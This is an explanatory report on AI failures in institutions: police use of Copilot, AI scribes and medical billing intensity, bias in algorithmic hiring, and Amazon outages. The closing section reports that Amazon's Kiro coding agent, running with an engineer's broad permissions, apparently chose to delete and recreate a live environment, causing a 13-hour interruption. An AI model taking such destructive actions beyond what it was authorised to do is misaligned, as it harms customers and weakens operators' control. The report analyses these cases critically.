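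The misconduct investigation was still open at the IOPC's last update, on 26 August. Investigators had examined more than 600 pieces of evidence and notified five people that their conduct was under investigation. Three of them may have committed gross misconduct. One is Guildford, who allegedly failed to ensure proper scrutiny of the written report. Another is a staff member who allegedly took inaccurate information from "AI searches" and then did nothing to keep it out of briefings. A notice does not mean that disciplinary proceedings will follow, and none of these allegations has yet been decided.

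### How common unrecorded use is

Security researchers call AI use outside an organisation's approved channels "shadow AI". It is hard to count, and the best recent evidence comes from managers' accounts. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed 32 people at 27 Australian organisations that run communications, energy or water services. These organisations are tightly regulated and adopt AI cautiously, so one might expect less shadow AI there than elsewhere.

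Interviewees at 26 of the 27 organisations described shadow AI as common. One estimated that "close to 80 or 90% of people" used it, and another admitted using it to prepare a technical report. Some said that system administrators, who have unusually wide access to computer networks, also used it. People often started using shadow AI before their organisation offered an approved tool and continued afterwards.

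The percentages are guesses by senior people, who do not see everything their staff do. The researchers recruited them through professional networks and asked what happened in their organisations. The study is better evidence that shadow AI exists in nearly all of these organisations than of how many employees use it. The interviews revealed no major incident. Interviewees mostly described people putting questions to public chatbots, and nobody reported AI controlling safety-critical equipment.

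Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues identify three ways this can weaken security. Staff may send data to outside services, software the organisation has already approved may acquire AI features that nobody has assessed, and managers may lose the records they need to reconstruct what happened. The Birmingham case resembles the third. The missing records mattered there because MPs and inspectors wanted an explanation, and a company that nobody investigates might never notice that it lacks them.

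A consultancy report in Australia shows that AI use can be permitted without being recorded. In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a review, worth about A$440,000, of the system the federal government uses to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist, and the *Australian Financial Review* reported this in August. The review also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o model, and agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. It did not publicly blame AI for the errors, though invented references are a common kind of hallucination. The employment department, which had commissioned the review, said the recommendations stood. The tool ran under the department's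 own licence, so this was probably not shadow AI, but readers of the first version could not have known that AI was used.

Green's suspension of Copilot may reduce the risk at West Midlands Police. The one Australian organisation that reported no shadow AI credited its early blocking of unapproved tools. But "no observed use" does not rule out hidden use, and interviewees elsewhere pointed out that people working from home or on site can use their own devices. A ban could also make staff less willing to admit where an answer came from. Requiring a source beside each factual claim would not depend on detecting AI use. If the silver commander's plan had said "Copilot, not checked" next to the West Ham match, an officer might have looked up the match in September, and Guildford could have seen where the claim came from before he spoke to MPs.

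## AI note-taking in US clinics and the size of medical bills

The trouble with AI note-taking in American medicine is harder to spot than the mistake in the police report, because the medical notes may contain no mistakes. Anyone could have found the police error by looking up the West Ham match. An AI scribe listens to a doctor and patient talking and drafts the medical note. Doctors like it, mostly because it saves them typing. Insurers say the fuller notes also produce higher bills for the same care. Hospitals dispute this, and the evidence so far is inconclusive.

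### From a conversation to a higher bill

American clinics usually charge for each visit separately. For a visit by an existing patient, the doctor or a specialist coder picks one of five billing codes, from level 1 to level 5. The level depends on how complex the medical decisions were or how much time the doctor spent, and higher levels pay more. Insurers don't observe the visit, so the note is the main evidence for the code.

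*AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026), a short overview from Congress's investigative agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes how a doctor's visit becomes an insurance claim. The AI scribe records the conversation and writes a summary, which the doctor reviews. A coder then reads the summary and the rest of the patient's record and chooses codes for the claim, often with software that suggests them. Some newer tools can choose the codes without a coder.

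Suppose a patient comes in about her blood pressure, and the doctor also reviews her diabetes and renews both prescriptions. A doctor who writes the note that evening might record only the blood pressure, which would support billing at level 3. The scribe's draft includes both conditions, and under the current coding rules two stable chronic illnesses treated with prescription drugs generally support level 4 for the same appointment. Level 4 is correct here because the doctor managed both illnesses. If the patient had only mentioned her diabetes in passing, billing at level 4 would be upcoding, which means billing for more complex care than the patient received.

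Notes seem to get longer when clinicians use AI scribes. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) describes a study that linked scribes to longer notes and modest time savings. The effect on coding intensity is disputed. Coding intensity means how many diagnoses a provider bills per visit or hospital stay, and how complex the billed care is. It can rise because patients are sicker, because records are more complete or because providers are upcoding.

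Small changes in it add up. Take a clinic with 10,000 visits a year from patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people. Half the visits are at level 3 and half at level 4. Medicare's 2026 rates vary by region, but they are roughly $95 for level 3 and $135 for level 4, so the clinic earns about $1.15 million. Now a tenth of all its visits move from level 3 to level 4:

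extra revenue = visits × share that moves up × difference in price = 10,000 × 0.1 × $40 = $40,000

The clinic's revenue rises by about 3.5% with no extra appointments. Medicare patients generally owe 20% of the price of a visit, so around $8,000 of the increase comes from them or their supplementary insurance. The analytics company Trilliant Health uses a range of $10 to $40 for each step between codes. If each step were worth $10 rather than $40, the clinic would gain $10,000.

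### Studies of clinics that adopted scribes

The most careful published estimate comes from *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026), which followed 1,565 doctors at the University of California San Francisco (UCSF) through about 1.2 million visits from January 2023 to April 2025. Of these doctors, 698 adopted an AI scribe. The study used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change among adopters with the change among non-adopters over the same weeks. It measured billing in relative value units, which Medicare uses to price medical work and which were worth about $32 each in 2025.

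Doctors with an AI scribe billed 1.81 more relative value units a week, worth about $3,044 a year at Medicare's rates. They also had 0.80 more visits a week. Insurers did not deny their claims more often.

UCSF reports these increases as 5.8% more billing and 2.8% more visits. So roughly half of the extra revenue seems to have come from seeing more patients, which is good for anyone waiting for an appointment. The rest came from billing 0.04 units more per visit, or about $1.30, compared with an average of $4 per visit in the invented clinic. Holmgren and colleagues could not tell whether this reflected more services, more accurate coding or upcoding. The doctors also chose whether to use a scribe. Before the scribe users started, their billing had moved in parallel with everyone else's, which makes the comparison more believable, but the study covers only one health system. A philanthropic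 gift to UCSF paid for part of the work.

Companies that sell scribes report much higher figures. Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026), a report on a workshop of hospital, insurance and technology leaders, cites a health system that gained $1,004 per provider per month, or about $12,000 a year. This is four times the UCSF estimate, and it comes from a report on customers of the scribe company Suki. Private insurers often pay more than Medicare, which could explain part of the gap. Companies also have an incentive to publicise the customers that gained the most.

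Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination* covers six large health systems that had publicly announced they were adopting AI scribes. Between 2018 and 2024, the share of visits billed at the two highest levels rose at all six, by 7 to 12 percentage points for established patients and 12 to 20 points for new ones. At one system, the share for new patients reached 80%.

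These are big increases, but the study has no comparison group, and scribes only became common towards the end of the period. The coding rules also changed in 2021, putting less weight on recording the patient's history and examination and more on decision-making or time. Trilliant Health's earlier work found that the share of visits coded as level 4 across all physician offices rose from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023. Much of the increase at the six systems might therefore have happened without scribes.

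Trilliant Health thinks the most likely explanation is that doctors used to under-code and the tools apply the rules more consistently. Its chief research officer, Allison Oakes, was more tentative in Healthcare Innovation's *What's the Link Between Ambient Scribes and Increased Coding Intensity?*, where she said there was no hard evidence either way. She said the company's main customers are generally hospitals and health systems, but she also described the insurers' complaint that a visit that used to cost $100 now costs $130 with no change in the patient's treatment.

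### The insurers' estimate and the anaemia codes

The largest figure comes from the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, a federation of insurers that together cover about a third of Americans. In March 2026 it estimated, using data from spring 2022 to early 2025, that more aggressive coding had added about $2.3 billion in spending. The association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing* divides this into $663 million for hospital stays and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care, and says both sums "may be" connected to AI tools or aggressive coding.

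Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), who work for Blue Health Intelligence, the insurers' data company, explain the method for hospital stays in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*. An American hospital usually gets one payment for a whole stay, and the payment is higher if the claim lists certain secondary diagnoses. The researchers calculated what insurers would have paid if the share of complex stays had remained at its 2022–2023 level, and treated the difference from actual payments as the cost of coding intensity. That difference would also include any extra spending caused by patients really becoming sicker. The brief covers only hospital stays, while over 70% of the $2.3 billion is outpatient spending.

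The share of complex stays rose by 13.1 percentage points at the tenth of hospitals where it grew fastest, compared with 4.2 points at the others. To check whether care had changed as well, the researchers looked at a code for anaemia caused by heavy bleeding in women giving birth. Severe cases may need a blood transfusion, which also appears in the claims.

| Share of maternity admissions | Spring 2022 | Early 2025 |
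|---|---|---|
| Hospitals where the code grew by over 30%: anaemia code | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Same hospitals: transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals: anaemia code | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Other hospitals: transfusion | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Shawn Stack of the Healthcare Financial Management Association (HFMA), whose members manage hospitals' finances, objects in HFMA's *Payer study* (2026) that doctors treat many such cases with iron or monitoring. This is a good objection, because if hospitals had started recording mild anaemia they used to leave out, use of the code would rise but transfusions would not. The fast-rising hospitals started at about half the rate of the others, which suggests they had been missing cases. But by 2025 they were well above the others, so catching up cannot fully explain the rise.

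An audit by one Blue Cross insurer is stronger evidence that some codes were wrong. At one hospital system, the share of maternity admissions with the code rose from 2.9% to 23.5% in two years. The insurer reviewed maternity cases there with its own obstetrician and found that under 20% met the clinical criteria for the diagnosis. However, the insurer had picked an extreme case and had a financial interest in the result.

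The link to AI is the weakest part of the argument. Wennberg and colleagues infer it mainly from timing, since coding rose as hospitals were buying these tools, and they cite press releases as evidence of the purchases. The association says it also reviewed hospitals publicly known to use AI. It gives one example, a facility whose complexity rating rose 6.7% after it announced the switch to AI, against 0.9% at others in the state. Yet studies that Wennberg and colleagues cite found that hospital coding was becoming more intense between 2012 and 2019, before the current tools. The anaemia code accounts for only $22 million, about 1% of the $2.3 billion. It also records a hospital diagnosis that software can pick up from a blood test, so it is better evidence about coding tools than about scribes in clinics.

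The association's second analysis, published in September, put the added cost of more complex hospital billing at $942 million over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023 (Niasse, 2026, *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*). Secondary conditions accounted for $653 million of that. Among patients having major bowel surgery, for example, diagnoses of partial blockage rose 55% and diagnoses of excess acid in the body rose 33%, without a matching increase in treatment. The $942 million estimate overlaps with the March one, so the two cannot be added together to give $3.2 billion. Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of clinical affairs, conceded that there "may be an element of correct coding" in the rise, but thought upcoding was more likely (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*).

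### Sicker patients, fuller notes or inflated codes

The *Fact Sheet* (2026) from the American Hospital Association, the hospitals' main lobby group, calls these claims "unsubstantiated". It says that patients are older and have more chronic disease, that simpler cases have moved out of hospitals, and that coding guidelines have changed. As evidence that patients are sicker, it cites a 5% rise between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, a standard measure of how complex a hospital's patients are. But the index is based on the same billing categories that are in dispute, so more intensive coding would raise it even if patients were no sicker.

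Ageing probably explains some of the long-run increase, but it doesn't explain well why use of a code triples in three years at some maternity units and barely changes at others. Under-recording explains that better. *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026) reports that companies that sell coding tools also make this argument. The hospital association also points out that insurers have faced lawsuits over exaggerating how sick their members are, which raises their payments from the government. Those lawsuits are a reason to distrust both sides' figures, but they aren't evidence about whether hospitals upcode.

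Hannah Neprash, a health economist at the University of Minnesota, told a conference in March that the truth was "probably somewhere in between". The explanations do predict different things, so better data could separate them:

| Explanation | What the data would show |
|---|---|
| Patients are sicker | Test results and death rates get worse too, including at clinics without AI |
| Doctors do more | Clinics with scribes bill for more visits, tests or procedures |
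| Earlier notes left work out | Independent coders who hear the recording agree with the higher code |
| The new codes are inflated | Independent coders who hear the recording choose a lower code |

Neprash and her colleague Paige Nong are working on the second row. *New research study will provide the first rigorous, nationwide evidence* (McDill, 2026) describes their plan to compare Medicare claims across the country before and after health systems adopted scribes, and to separate extra visits from more intensive coding. They expected to finish in December 2026. Researchers will not be able to tell from claims alone whether a higher code was justified, because they also need the conversation between clinician and patient.

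Trilliant Health argues that such an audit should be easy because the scribe makes a record of every visit. GAO is less confident, since some tools may not keep recordings or transcripts. Where recordings exist, a good test would have doctors write their usual notes for a sample of visits while the scribe drafts its own. Coders who did not know which note was which could then code both and compare the results with the recording. This would measure the scribe's effect on the code for the same visit.

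### Why an accurate note can still raise spending

Accuracy checks compare an AI scribe's notes with what the doctor and patient said, and a coding tool's codes with an expert's. GAO mentions a developer that reports over 95% accuracy at one health system, and says there are few independent studies. Even perfect accuracy would not rule out higher bills. In the invented clinic, all 10,000 notes could be correct and every code could match its note, and Medicare and its patients would still pay $40,000 more.

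This happens because the prices were set when busy doctors left things out of their notes. If notes become complete and the price of each code stays the same, spending rises without any change in care. The Peterson Health Technology Institute concludes that more intensive coding would be inflationary "even if accurate". The extra spending is not always wasteful, since some of it pays doctors for work they had been doing without credit, and clinics with very sick patients may have been underpaid for years.

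The other checks miss the same problem. A compliance reviewer checks whether the note supports the billing code, and a fuller note supports it better. The doctor who approves the note is the human in the loop, but has no reason to choose a lower code when the higher one is defensible. Even the steady denial rate at UCSF is weak reassurance, because an insurer that asks for evidence of complexity will find more of it in a longer note.

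Monitoring by the clinic after deployment would not necessarily help. Researchers have mostly measured time and workload. *Beyond Time Saved*, a 2026 paper on how to evaluate these tools, cites a review of 23 generally low-quality studies in which scribes moderately reduced the burden of documentation. A clinic that tracked its own results would see less typing and more revenue, and would probably be pleased with both. Insurers pay the added cost first, followed by patients through their charges and employers and workers through their premiums. Economists call this an externality, a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. In Poland, a hospital that kept careful records could at least find the drop in its own data. In the US, the alarm came from insurers, who hold claims from many hospitals and also profit from paying less.

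Clinics may intend some of the increase in billing. *Policy brief*, a 2025 paper on scribes and the "coding arms race", describes how vendors have moved from promising to save doctors time to promising more revenue. In comments included in *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era*, some doctors said the tools did not help them see more patients, and many valued them for completeness and help with coding. A clinic that buys a scribe to increase revenue intends to bill more. Presumably no clinic buys one to raise its patients' insurance premiums, so the higher premiums are the unintended consequence here.

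### How insurers have responded

Some insurers now use automatic downcoding, in which software lowers a billing code that looks too high and the insurer pays the lower rate. The Peterson Health Technology Institute reports that some also compare doctors' codes with those of colleagues who have similar patients. The American Hospital Association complains that insurers often downcode without reading the medical record, so doctors have to appeal to get paid, and that insurers often reverse the decision. Several insurers have paused or withdrawn downcoding policies after protests from doctors and scrutiny from state regulators. Legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict the use of AI for downcoding.

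Across-the-board cuts can also hurt clinics that never bought a scribe. Suppose a second clinic starts out identical to the invented one, with 5,000 visits at level 4, and changes nothing. The first clinic now has 6,000. To recover its extra $40,000, the payer cuts the price of every level 4 visit by about $3.64. Total spending is back where it started, but the clinic with the scribe is still about $18,000 ahead, and the one without it has lost the same amount. Its cheapest defence may be to buy a scribe too. The Peterson Health Technology Institute warns of roughly this, and notes that hospitals without such tools tend to be smaller, more rural and independent. (Hiring, discussed next, has its own version of the problem of many organisations adopting similar tools.)

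Mehmet Oz, who runs the agency in charge of Medicare, said in September that AI would "turbocharge" medical billing and raise costs in the short term (Hughes, 2026, *AI will inflate healthcare costs before lowering them, Oz says*). He thought long-term savings would make up for the increase.

Participants in the Peterson workshop generally favoured changing what insurers pay for each code. One proposal would adjust the price of level 4 and 5 visits only at practices whose coding suddenly becomes more intense. This would spare clinics whose coding had not changed, but it would also penalise a practice that had under-recorded its work for years and had just started recording it correctly, unless somebody first checked a sample of its visits.

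## Hiring: recruiters who follow AI scores and applicants who write with AI

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, prescribes a calculation for checking AI hiring tools for bias. It was the first law in the world to require published bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Employers may use certain automated tools to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has examined the tools within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tools.

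### What a bias audit calculates

The auditor compares how often people from different groups get through. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) calls the result an impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

The selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who move forward. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of the group scoring above the median. Federal guidance on job discrimination treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign if the gap is also statistically significant. New York's rule makes employers publish the ratio but sets no pass mark.

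Suppose two employers use the same vendor's tool:

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 | 35 of 100 | 0.70 |
| Employer B | 50 of 100 | 49 of 100 | 0.98 |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 84 of 200 | 0.84 |

Employer A has a problem under the federal standard. But New York lets an auditor pool data from several employers, as long as any employer already using the tool contributes its own. Employer A can therefore rely on a pooled audit with a result of 0.84.

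In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.2 million real job applications that 156 employers had screened with tools from one vendor, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played short online games, and a model for each position either recommended them or did not. Overall, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white ones, a ratio of 0.90. When the researchers tested each position separately, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of those with enough data, even though pymetrics had tried to remove bias from every model. These positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. Adverse impact can start an investigation but doesn't prove illegal discrimination, and about 60% of applicants had not stated their race.

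A ratio for each position would fix the pooling problem but still wouldn't show how recruiters use the score. When a tool scores candidates, the auditor needs only the scores, so the calculation leaves out the recruiters' decisions. When a tool selects candidates, the auditor may count who got an interview, which mixes the tool's choices with the recruiters'. Neither figure shows whom the recruiters would have picked without the tool.

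Whether the law covers a tool also depends on how recruiters use it. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that believes its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can decide that the law doesn't apply, without anyone having to test that belief.

Enforcement has been weak as well. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller, which called the city's enforcement "ineffective". City officials found one problem in the published bias audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and three-quarters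 never reached the responsible department. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, so enforcement may improve, but this would mostly lead to better calculations of the same ratio.

### How closely people follow a biased recommendation

In an experiment reported in *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington recruited 575 people in the US online to act as recruiters, and 528 of them provided usable data. They screened résumés for 16 occupations, half of them well paid and half poorly paid. For each vacancy, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white, two were from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable. Anyone who avoided the unsuitable candidate therefore had to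 choose more people from one racial group than from the other.

Each participant did this four times, first without AI and then with recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers simulated the recommendations. They based the moderate bias on how three real language models ranked similar résumés, and they also reversed it, so that some participants saw an AI that favoured the non-white candidates. For well-paid jobs, the results were:

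| AI recommendation | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often participants did |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Moderate bias towards the others | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Severe bias towards the others | 0% | 9% |

The percentages for participants are estimates from a statistical model fitted to 1,526 decisions. People's choices differed significantly from the AI's only when the bias was severe, and even then they stayed close.

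Participants who thought poorly of the AI's recommendations could still be swayed by them. For well-paid jobs, those who rated the recommendations as low quality were still about 45% less likely to favour white candidates when the AI strongly favoured non-white candidates. Those who called the recommendations unimportant mostly resisted severe bias that matched familiar stereotypes, but their choices shifted by about 49% when the bias went against those stereotypes. People may be better at noticing a bias they have been warned about.

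The design probably exaggerates how much recruiters defer to AI. Participants had four equally good candidates and four minutes, so it was reasonable to use the recommendation to break the tie, and following it had no downside for them. Most of them were not professional recruiters. The researchers also excluded the 15% of original trials in which participants chose the unsuitable candidate. But real recruiters also have to choose quickly between similar candidates, and racial bias matters even when it only breaks ties.

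Taking an implicit association test first may have helped. The test uses reaction times to measure how strongly someone links, for example, race with social status. Participants who took it first chose candidates who went against the stereotype up to 13% more often. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems’ hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests that companies could include such tests in hiring training. The evidence is thin, because the overall interaction between task order and job type was statistically significant but none of the individual comparisons were. The result also suggests that people chose less stereotypically in general, which is different from relying less on the AI.

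These reviewers worked under the conditions that human oversight policies usually require. They could see every résumé, they were free to disagree, and no manager was pressing them to accept the tool's choice. They still could not spot a moderate bias, because each shortlist looked reasonable by itself. A recruiter who fills one vacancy at a time is in the same position. To find the bias, somebody has to add up the choices across many vacancies and compare them with choices recruiters made without seeing the score.

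Following AI scores should make hiring fairer if the tool is less biased than the recruiters. Bommasani and colleagues cite earlier research with mixed results, including a study in which people who used algorithmic recommendations discriminated more than people who judged alone.

### What a tailored letter used to tell an employer

Applicants also use AI, which changes what employers can learn from an application. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how something can be informative because it takes effort to produce. Suppose that a letter tailored to the job improves an applicant's chances enough to be worth 20 minutes of work. A good programmer quickly sees what the job requires and writes one in 10 minutes. A weak programmer would need 40 minutes, so they send a standard letter. The employer can pick out the good programmers by their tailored letters, even if the letters contain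 no proof of skill. If a chatbot then cuts the time to one minute for both, both send tailored letters and the employer can no longer tell them apart.

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs and send a written proposal with each bid. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and of the platform's own AI writing tool in April 2023. A language model scored proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how well they fitted the job, and the researchers marked down text that a worker had copied from an earlier proposal. They also measured how long workers took to apply after opening the job advertisement.

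Before ChatGPT, tailoring a proposal improved a worker's chance of being hired. A score one standard deviation higher helped as much as cutting the bid by $25.67, when bids averaged about $149. Workers scored higher when they spent longer on a proposal, and those who had spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating.

By the spring and summer of 2024, the same improvement was worth $14.85. Proposals written with the platform's tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals written before ChatGPT. Among these AI-written proposals, spending more time was associated with a lower score. A high score no longer predicted a five-star job. Employers also received an average of 63 applications per job, up from 29.

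Employers' interest in tailoring started to fall soon after ChatGPT appeared and fell further when the platform added its tool, which fits the signalling explanation. But the study had no comparison group of employers unaffected by AI, and other changes in the market may have played a part. Applicants also spent less than two minutes on most proposals before ChatGPT, so the result may not apply to a letter that someone spends an evening on.

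Galdin and Silbert modelled the market before ChatGPT, estimated each worker's ability within the model, and then simulated hiring without written proposals. Employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Good workers tended to charge more, which put them at a disadvantage when employers had little besides price and reputation to judge them by. Nobody has observed these shifts in actual hiring. The simulation assumes that proposals tell employers nothing, whereas the $14.85 suggests that employers still found some use for them in 2024. It also leaves out any new tests that employers might introduce.

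Help with writing does not always make hiring worse. Emma Wiles, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton found that algorithmic help with résumés increased hires. Galdin and Silbert acknowledge that this result, from a setting similar to theirs, contradicts the signalling explanation. Clearer writing might help an employer recognise a good worker whose résumé was previously hard to follow.

If the employer also uses a language model to read applications, AI-written text may have an advantage of its own. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports that language models tend to favour résumés they wrote themselves. One possible explanation is that models rate text more highly when it resembles what they would produce. An applicant who writes without AI, or uses a different model from the employer's, could then lose to someone no better qualified. New York's bias audit would not reveal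 this, because it compares applicants by sex, race and ethnicity, not by how they wrote their résumés.

### The same rejection from many employers

A biased or mistaken model does more damage when many employers use it. Suppose an applicant applies to ten employers, and each rejects 40% of its applicants. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is 0.4 to the power of ten, or about one in 9,500. If all ten use the same model with the same criteria, the chance is 40%, because they will all make the same decision. Researchers call this shared dependence algorithmic monoculture, and *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) predicts that even partly shared components will make outcomes more alike.

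*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) retells the story of Kyle Behm, an American jobseeker rejected by one firm after another. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

Among people who applied to ten positions through one vendor, pymetrics, the models rejected 4% from all ten, more than Bommasani and colleagues would expect if the decisions were independent. Pymetrics kept each applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for later applications, so one poor performance could count against someone for most of a year. This is probably a more common reason for the repeated rejections than different employers using exactly the same model, which sometimes happened but explains few of them.

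Some of these people may have been weak candidates whom ten independent recruiters would also have rejected. The researchers had no separate measure of applicants' quality. They compared their results with an earlier experiment in which economists sent fictitious applications to 108 large US companies, where rejections looked independent. But the economists had made these applications about equally appealing, which removed the differences in quality that would lead separate employers to reject the same person. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the 4% comes from sharing a vendor.

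When the researchers ran 939 applicants through 495 of the vendor's models, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. But applicants in the simulation had to apply for 25 positions to bring their chance of being rejected for every one below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions had been independent. Most real applicants in the data had applied for only one. These findings all come from game-based tests from before 2023, and employers who screen résumés with the same few language models could produce either more or fewer shared rejections.

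An employer can still have good reasons to use the shared tool. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan model firms that choose between a shared algorithm and their own less accurate judgement. They show that even when each firm gains accuracy by choosing the algorithm, the firms' hiring can get worse overall.

### Experiments in which AI improved hiring

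Some of the best evidence in favour of AI comes from tools that interview candidates and give recruiters information that a résumé lacks. *Better Together* (2025) describes two field experiments on a recruitment platform. One randomised whether recruiters saw a report on each candidate's AI interview, and the other made the AI interview a required step in live hiring. Human interviewers then assessed the shortlisted candidates without knowing how they had been shortlisted. Candidates shortlisted with the AI's information passed 17.5 to 20 percentage points more often than those shortlisted from résumés alone. The standard errors are large (8.5 and 11.8 points), so the higher estimate is statistically compatible with no improvement.

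These results are evidence against the view that AI generally harms hiring. An AI interview may even be able to replace the tailored letter as a sign of interest, since it takes the applicant time. In *Better Together*, some candidates dropped out instead of doing the AI interview, and finishing it seemed to reflect how much they wanted a job more than how well they would have performed. That could be useful to an employer, but it shifts some of the work of screening to applicants, who may have to sit through an interview for every application. The experiments measured success mainly from the employer's side, and they did not test what happens to someone rejected by the same AI interviewer at ten companies.

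### What one employer could find out

An employer could detect several of these problems with its own records. It could calculate the impact ratio for each position, and have recruiters screen a random sample of applications before they see the scores. To test whether its model gives AI-written text higher scores, it could have a chatbot reword some résumés without changing the facts, then compare the scores of the two versions. It could also check whether people who wrote better letters turned out to be better employees, though it would have no such information about the people it rejected. These checks all need many applications, and a firm that fills three vacancies a year will never have enough shortlists to distinguish a moderate bias from chance.

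Employers might not see a problem when they lose good applicants because letters have become uninformative. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, employers hired less able people but ended up slightly better off because they also paid them less, and workers bore the loss.

An employer can't see correlated rejection in its own data, because an applicant rejected by ten companies appears there as one ordinary rejection. The vendor can see it if it uses the same identifier for an applicant across its clients, as pymetrics did. US regulators mostly can't, because the workforce figures they get from larger employers are anonymous totals. Pymetrics shared its data voluntarily, but Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from doing the same. They want legislators to consider requiring vendors to give researchers access.

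## Amazon: AI usage targets, coding agents and outages

Amazon, the US retailer and cloud computing company, wanted its developers to adopt AI and tracked how many were using it. It launched an AI coding tool called Kiro in July 2025 and pushed staff to use it, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Its target was for more than 80% of developers to use AI each week. Using it once in the week was enough to count, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

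Kiro is an AI agent, a system that can take actions such as editing files or running commands as well as return text. Early in 2026, internal leaderboards also began ranking staff by the number of tokens they used, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. A token is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, usually a short word or part of a longer one, and AI companies generally charge by the token. A question to a chatbot might use a few hundred tokens, while an agent can use millions because it rereads files and its own earlier steps as it works.

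Outsiders know about Amazon's outages mainly from the Financial Times, which cited employees and internal documents, and from Amazon, which says the newspaper got important facts wrong. Amazon published rebuttals on 20 February and 11 March 2026 (Quinn, 2026, *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*). The incident records are not public, so several of the disagreements remain unresolved.

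### The December interruption and the agent's permissions

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, let the coding agent Kiro make changes to a live system. The agent's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment" (the software and settings the service ran on), and the interruption lasted 13 hours. This account comes from GeekWire's summary of a Financial Times report, which cited four people familiar with the matter.

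Amazon accepts that an engineer was using Kiro but calls this a "coincidence". In its first rebuttal, it blames "misconfigured access controls". It says the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions. That region was in mainland China. Amazon also says no customer asked about the interruption. A far more disruptive AWS outage two months earlier came from a bug in automation software, according to Amazon, so the company can have serious failures without AI agents.

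The two sides also disagree about a second incident. Tom's Hardware's *AWS outages caused by AI coding bot blunder, report claims* reports that a senior AWS employee told the Financial Times about at least two outages in which engineers "let the AI resolve an issue without intervention". Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. The denial therefore leaves open whether an AI tool contributed to the event.

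In a cloud system, an engineer has a role, which is a set of permissions to view, change or delete things, and an agent the engineer starts can receive the same role. TechRadar's unnamed sources said this was the practice at Amazon, and that the tools' output did not need the approval a person's work would. Amazon says Kiro requests authorisation by default before acting, and that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Neither Amazon nor the sources explained what happened to the default request. Somebody may have approved the deletion without reading the request closely, or turned the requests off beforehand.

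Companies often give experienced engineers more permissions than they need day to day. This saves time in an emergency, and few engineers would delete a working system to fix a small fault. Companies grant the permissions partly because they trust engineers not to do that, but an agent can inherit them without anyone checking whether it can be trusted in the same way. Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* quotes Brent Ellis, an analyst at the research company Forrester, as saying that an AI "will use whatever resources it has access to" to reach its goal. His claim fits what the newspaper's sources described, but it is too general because agents differ in training and instructions.

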